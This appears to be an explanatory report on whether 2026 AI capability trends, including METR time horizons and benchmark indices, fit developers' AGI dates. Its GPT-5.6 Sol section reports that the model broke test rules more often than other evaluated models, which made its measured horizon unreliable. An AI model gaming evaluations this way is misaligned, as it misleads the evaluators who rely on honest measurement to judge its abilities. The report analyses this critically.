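# Are AI capability trends through 2026 on pace for developers' AGI dates before 2030?

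## The dates developers have given and what each date refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, but three leading developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have given dates for AGI or something close to it. The dates range from late 2026 to about 2030.

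Developers' dates rest largely on extrapolation. For more than a decade, AI models have improved in a fairly regular way as developers gave them more computing power and training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarizes the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He writes that if the trend continues, which he calls "not certain", AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He adds that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

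Anyone can check an argument of this form against measurements if the date refers to something definite, but often it does not. At a World Economic Forum conversation between Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the host described AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything". Google (2025) had defined it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet Google's definition and still fall far short of the host's, so a date for AGI means little unless one knows which definition it uses.

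### Anthropic: powerful AI

Anthropic's preferred term is "powerful AI". The company put a date on it in March 2025, when the White House was collecting outside advice for a national AI Action Plan. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties that such a system will have:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
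- command of every interface open to a person who does digital work, which covers text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet;
- the ability to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification and feedback when it needs them, as a very capable employee would;
- the ability to act on the physical world through digital connections to laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

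Anthropic worded the timing in three ways. In the body of the submission, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission's introduction, it predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. If powerful AI arrives in the summer of 2028, the prediction on the web page will have been wrong and the one in the introduction right. The sentence in the body will have been neither, because "as soon as" sets only the earliest date.

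Amodei's January 2026 essay repeats a longer and more demanding definition from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, with six properties. Four correspond to the list above but set a higher bar in places. For example, the system must be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" and use its interfaces with more skill than the most capable people in the world. The other two are that the computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can work separately or together as human colleagues would. Amodei summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic used the same phrase in its submission to illustrate powerful AI, but left the speed and the number of copies out of the formal list. A single slow, expensive system as capable as a Nobel laureate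 could therefore meet the 2025 list but not the essay's definition.

Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and in the same sentence that it could be considerably further out. Later in the essay he gave it a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few. Retellings tend to omit the possibility of a longer wait. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, that such systems may arrive as soon as the next one to two years, without mentioning that they could take longer.

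In June 2026 Amodei changed the phrasing again, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is the likely result if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". Counted from the month of writing, the January window runs from early 2027 to early 2028, and the June window from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The June window starts about half a year later than the one on the March 2025 web page and ends more than a year later. This shift may not mean much, because "a year or two" is a loose expression and the June sentence is conditional. But a window counted from the present moves with the calendar, so there is never a date on which it is plainly wrong.

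Since the autumn Amodei has written more about how fast AI ought to advance than about when powerful AI will arrive. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported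 that Anthropic had delayed training. If developers or governments slow AI development, powerful AI could arrive later than Anthropic's dates even if Amodei judged the technology correctly.

### Google DeepMind: a planning assumption and two personal forecasts

Google DeepMind's best-known date comes from an April 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The researchers said they were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems (in the ordinary sense, not Anthropic's) will exist, but found it "plausible that they will be developed by 2030". They planned for Exceptional AGI, level 4 on a scale that Morris and colleagues had proposed, which means a system that, across a wide range of tasks needing no physical work, does at least as well as a skilled adult at the 99th percentile. This standard is much higher than the one in Google's announcement of the paper,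 which was human-level performance on most tasks.

The researchers listed the 2030 date among their background assumptions. They concluded that, because the time left may be very short, engineers should be able to add safety measures quickly to the way they already train models. They also allowed for a feedback loop in which AI automates research and progress speeds up sharply, leaving little time to react. This reasoning holds even if Exceptional AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, as long as the chance that it will is large enough to make waiting a bad plan.

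Hassabis, by contrast, stated an expectation in a May 2026 interview, Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now considered 2029 possible, because of growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also told Axios that he had chosen some of his more dramatic phrases, such as the "foothills of the singularity", to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. That remark concerned his wording, not his dates, but the dates are also public statements made with an audience in mind.

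Five months later, the Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029, and quoted him as "updating nearer and nearer". The centre of his estimate had moved about a year earlier, whereas Amodei's window had been moving later.

Hassabis also sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He wants it to perform consistently across all of them, without the odd weak spots of present models. He has long held that a system must be able to form its own scientific hypotheses, not only prove those people give it. His proposed test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

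Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes "Minimal AGI" from "Full AGI." In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave Minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected Full AGI three to six years after it. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that he had since put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, then thirteen months away, at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

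The two founders give similar dates but define AGI differently. Hassabis uses the term for something close to what Legg calls full AGI. If Minimal AGI came at the end of 2027 and Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between the two still held, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year after the range Hassabis gave in October. Legg may since have shortened the gap, but going by the published statements, the company has no single date for AGI.

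### OpenAI: an intern and a researcher

OpenAI's two dates are for automating AI research, a narrower goal than AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced both in a livestream in October 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget report, quotes him as saying "we think it is plausible" to have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman called these objectives the core thrust of the company's research programme. His wording is cautious, but the dates are goals because the company has committed money and staff to them.

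On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the first goal met. Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days, and the claim depends on that definition. Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference later that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

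OpenAI introduces the claim with "according to our measurements", and Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that one company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, and it applies to more than the headline number. OpenAI used another AI system to classify sessions by whether its agents (AI models that use tools and take many steps to finish a task) succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and it left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The company described its measurement efforts as preliminary.

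OpenAI did not lower the bar on task length to meet its deadline. In March 2026 Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had already described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. It is less clear whether OpenAI lowered the bar on independence. Heaven's article described an "autonomous" research intern, while in September the intern worked "under human direction". The difference matters because OpenAI reported that over the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a working day or less, had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. The announcement also reports 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human labour in the research organisation, but as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern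 Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. The claim is credible if held to the exact words of the definition, but the comparison with a human intern is misleading, because a human intern can usually spend a week on a loosely described problem and come back with something useful.

The second goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is less clearly defined. OpenAI now describes it as a system that can advance deep learning (the technique behind current AI models) and alignment (the work of making AI act as people intend) under human supervision. The company reports "strong progress" towards it. Heaven's article described a more ambitious goal, a full multi-agent research system by 2028, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center". The goal can therefore be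 read modestly or ambitiously, and OpenAI will presumably choose which reading to apply when the date arrives.

OpenAI may also fall behind schedule by choice. It paused some training in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, and wrote that it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system sufficiently safe. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the weekend of the intern announcement, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

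### Forecasts, possibilities and goals

These statements are of three kinds, and it is easy to hold one of them to the standard of another.

A forecast states what someone believes will happen, and it is wrong if the event hasn't happened by the given date or happens much earlier. When the forecaster gives a probability, a single outcome is little evidence of whether that probability was accurate. If Minimal AGI has not arrived by January 2028, for example, Legg gave that outcome a 35% chance, and it would take a series of such forecasts to judge his percentages. Forecasts without a fixed date or a probability are even weaker, because the forecaster can renew them every year.

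Google DeepMind's "plausible by 2030" presents Exceptional AGI as a possibility to prepare for, meaning one it would be imprudent to rule out. The claim does not become false if 2030 ends without such a system. It fails if the chance was negligible all along, so that the preparation was wasted. As a guide to preparation, it also fails if such systems arrive before the safety measures are ready.

A company that sets a goal for a certain date also controls much of the outcome. It can miss the goal because the technology was harder than it hoped, but also because it ran short of computing power, changed its plans or slowed down for safety, so a missed goal is weak evidence about what was technically possible. The company can also use a generous definition to say it has met the goal while the capability people had in mind is still missing. A forecast with an outside judge doesn't have this problem.

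| Who and when | Date and wording | What it refers to | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI, four properties | Possibility |
| Anthropic, web page, March 2025 | "we expect", late 2026 or early 2027 | Powerful AI, same four properties | Forecast |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "decent chance" in 1–2 years, "very strong chance" in the next few | Powerful AI, six properties, including speed and millions of copies | Forecast |
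| Amodei, June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | Conditional forecast |
| Google DeepMind, safety paper, April 2025 | "plausible" by 2030 | Exceptional AGI: 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Possibility |
| Hassabis, May 2026 (Axios) | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Forecast |
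| Hassabis, October 2026 (The Free Press Journal) | Within two to three years: late 2028 to late 2029 | The same | Forecast |
| Legg, November 2026 (Digg) | Provisionally 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Forecast |
| OpenAI, first goal | September 2026; declared met on September 6 | Research intern: well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under human direction | Goal |
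| OpenAI, second goal | March 2028 | Automated AI researcher: advances AI research under human supervision | Goal |

### How one system can pass and fail

The definitions in the table have no fixed order in which a system must meet them. A company could build a system that proves theorems no mathematician has been able to prove, answers questions in biology and engineering better than the best specialists, and completes any clearly specified piece of research that would take a skilled person three days. The same system might still fail at a six-week project that requires it to work out what the client really needs, notice in the third week that the original question was a poor one, and keep track of what it promised to whom. It might lose track of the work after a few days and need a person to correct it repeatedly.

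This system meets OpenAI's definition of a research intern, which involves well-defined tasks directed by a person. It has the first property on Anthropic's list for powerful AI, a Nobel laureate's intellect, but lacks the third, the ability to work independently on tasks that can take weeks. It would count as Exceptional AGI if an assessor tested the required "wide range" of tasks with proofs, programs and technical reports, but not if the assessor included managing a project. It is not AGI in Hassabis's sense, because its abilities are too uneven.

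Most people can see a six-week job through, such as organising a house move or training a new colleague while doing their own work. On a natural reading of Legg's definition, a system that couldn't do this would not qualify as Minimal AGI, even if it outperformed Nobel Prize winners in their own subjects. A system with the abilities of a reliable, ordinary office worker could qualify, yet fall far short of powerful AI or the 99th percentile.

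The same news can therefore be relevant to one date and barely relevant to another. A newly proved theorem is evidence about the first of Anthropic's four properties but is almost irrelevant to Legg's 65%. Evidence that AI can stay on course through a long, untidy task would support both.

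## How METR measures the length of task an AI can finish

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI and OpenAI's definition of a research intern both depend partly on how long a task the system can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closest to measuring this ability. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. The longest 50% horizon was about two seconds in 2019 and about a working week in November 2026.

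In early 2025, AI capabilities were plainly growing fast, yet models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often have the skill and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together. METR therefore chose to measure tasks by length, meaning the time a person needs to do them. If the explanation is right, that time should predict whether a model can do a task, and METR found that it was a strong predictor.

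### From timed tasks to a single number

METR calculates every horizon from a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

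Skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, are then timed doing the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success, and that they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which gives one slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

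METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fixes technical faults using a small set of practice tasks. It next runs the model six independent times on every task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers check any run in which the model may have scored without really doing the task. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

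METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the model's successes and failures. One can write it like this:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(H / t)))

P is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the H and β that best match the model's results. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and P is one half, which is why H is the 50% horizon. The logarithm also makes the step from one hour to two count the same as the step from four hours to eight, which is useful because the tasks range from seconds to more than a working day of human time.

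Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 54 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 45 | 75% | 3 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 50% | 1 |
| 16 hours | 15 | 25% | 1/3 |

Each time the tasks become four times longer, the number of successes per failure falls by two-thirds. One curve can therefore pass through all four points, with H at 4 hours and β at about 0.55. Real results scatter, so the fitted curve only approximates them. The model's 50% horizon is H, or 4 hours. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which it would succeed four times for every failure. That length must be between 15 minutes and 1 hour, and the formula gives about 42 minutes.

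Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to about a sixth here, and the gap can be just as wide for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so if β stays about the same from one model to the next, both horizons double at about the same pace. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

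METR estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs at random from its data and refitting the curve. The 95% interval is the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. It accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for error in the human times.

### What the number is not

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can run unattended for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes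 a new fault.

The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success at each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore little help in predicting whether the model can do a particular task.

METR also warns against turning the horizon into a share of jobs that AI could automate. Its human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. In *The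 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own work are far shorter than METR's.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its main series is most relevant to OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher, because much of that system's work would be machine learning and programming. The series is weaker evidence about the full range of human cognition that Hassabis requires for AGI.

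### The estimates from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The March 2025 paper covered twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. According to emptysqua.re's summary, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every seven months. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR saw no sign of the levelling off that would justify an S-shaped trend.

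By August 2025, the length of task an AI could finish seemed to be growing somewhat faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He judged the speedup to be smaller than the large jump some people had expected from much heavier spending on training.

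In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with more tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows several of the new estimates beside those from the original suite, along with estimates for later models that METR tested on TH1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 95% interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
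| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Using TH1.1, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in early March, two days after METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Cotra works at METR but still advised against taking the figure literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing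 tasks.

METR published its next major update on November 20, 2026, with a set of longer tasks called TH2. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, more than ten times GPT-5's horizon on TH1.1.

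Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure, so anyone who takes it as the original rate will conclude that the pace has hardly changed.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

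To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. As models improved, it ran out of tasks that were hard enough. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and only 14 of the 170 were expected to take eight hours or more. TH1.1 raised that number to 31 out of 228, but within a few weeks that was also too few. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in the data for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

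With so few long tasks in the suite, a small difference in success rate makes a large difference to the horizon. If the model in the invented example had succeeded at 60% of the four-hour tasks instead of 50%, on a curve just as steep, its horizon would have been 6.7 hours instead of 4. That difference is about two tasks out of 19. This helps explain why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, while for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is near the middle of the suite, the upper end is only about three times the lower end.

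The lengths of the long tasks are doubtful. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 and used estimates for the other 26, partly because of cost. Timing three people on a 40-hour task would mean paying for three weeks of skilled work, and would produce no usable time if all three failed.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation to test how much these weaknesses matter. The intervals became only 14% wider. An error that pushed all the human times in the same direction would matter more. If it were as large as the usual spread between people, it would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only successful attempts, which may make its human times too short, because people who failed might have succeeded with more time. When ErnestScribbler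 accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But METR's contractors need time to learn an unfamiliar project, which makes its human times too long by the standard of someone who already works there. These two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. New testing software accounted for a small part of the difference. METR said that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new estimates generally lay within the old intervals, so the two versions do not contradict each other, but a 55% increase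 is more than half a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at the TH1.1 pace.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 added a problem of a different kind. The model broke the rules of the test more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. The horizon then depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of the rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
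|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is between five and six years of full-time work. Leaving out the runs made that interval so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no other runs.

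None of the three treatments is clearly right. When a model breaks the rules, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, while counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do. The standard method is a sensible way to discourage cheating, but it measures ability poorly. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

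METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It based this on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it, the model can't count as separate evidence for that trend. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's text before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

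### What the longer tasks in TH2 repair

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, on which models did worse.

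The longer tasks address the most pressing fault, the shortage of tasks that the best models fail. They should also narrow the intervals. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Having more long tasks should also make the suite less vulnerable to what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, since METR could discard some runs without losing most of its evidence about the longest tasks.

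TH2 improves the human times much less. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they were all wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon could actually be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours would be above the TH1.1 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so the claim that horizons grew during 2026 is safer than the claim that they reached 40 hours.

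The meaning of a task's length also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that a typical one-hour task, such as finding a single bug, is almost impossible to divide between several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and most projects that take years consist of many smaller pieces. If every large project could be divided into small enough pieces, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people who divide a project well usually understand the whole of it, and splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Even so, going from 40 hours to 80 may be a different kind of step from going from one hour to two.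 A horizon of several months could be easier to reach than it sounds, or could mean little more than a horizon of two weeks.

### Whether the doubling has really become faster

The published doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 4.3 and then to 3.6. METR changed its tasks at both steps, so the faster pace could in principle come from the tasks and not from the models. Fortunately, METR reported doubling times on both the original suite and TH1.1, for three different periods:

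| Models released | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, so the difference between them is roughly the effect of changing the tasks. The doubling time is about a fifth shorter with TH1.1, whether measured since 2023 or since 2024. But it also falls within each column, which a change of tasks can't explain. On the original suite, it was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024. The change of tasks therefore accounts for some of the faster doubling, but probably not most of it.

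The table also shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR found in January for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it found for models since 2024. Faisal gives no starting year for the November figure, so we can't tell from the three headline numbers whether progress sped up again during 2026, held steady, or slowed slightly.

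METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Elsewhere the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those two years reflects the uneven scale.

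The scale can't explain the growth after the best models passed 30 minutes. On TH1.1 the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models with wide confidence intervals aren't enough to establish a trend, but the fast pace clearly continued past the point where the scale becomes regular.

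Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time than for the horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. In each variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. Suppose that METR's times are correct at one hour but twice as long as they should be at 40 hours. A rise from 1 hour to 40 would then look like 5.3 doublings when it was really 4.3, and a reported doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.4. Such an error is possible because METR mostly estimates the long times and mostly measures the short ones. ErnestScribbler also suggests a related bias that he could not test. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them sooner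 than the people who did the easier tasks would have, so the recorded growth would be too slow.

Even a doubling time of 4.4 months is far shorter than seven months. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend through 2025 would have brought the best horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it is more than twice what that trend implied. For the horizon to fit the trend, METR's times for long tasks would have to be at least double the true times.

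The acceleration is probably real for the kind of work METR tests, and a doubling time of three and a half to four and a half months is a reasonable reading of the evidence. It is much less certain that the acceleration extends to other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on several measures and, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reports one on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A program can quickly check answers in both fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for those that succeed. Epoch found no acceleration on another measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

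Reinforcement learning also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, matching the figure reported in November. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning several times over at little extra cost while that spending is a small share of the budget, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The November figure shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

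## Benchmark scores and the tasks they leave out

METR's time horizon comes from a single set of tasks, most of them in software. Developers also test their models on benchmarks in mathematics, science, law and office work, each with fixed questions or tasks and a fixed way of marking them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

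Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to follow progress for longer. The index covers far more subjects than METR's tasks, but only the kinds of work that people have turned into benchmarks. It mostly leaves out work whose success nobody can check quickly, and several of the developers' dates depend on such work.

### How the index joins many benchmarks

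Models released years apart rarely take the same tests, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Epoch links them through models released in between. If a 2024 model took both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores help show how much harder the second test is. Epoch can then compare a 2023 model that took only the easy test with a 2026 model that took only the hard one.

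In practice Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with capability in place of task length. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 98%. Going from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 160 to 170 adds only 10, although the model has improved by the same amount on Epoch's scale.

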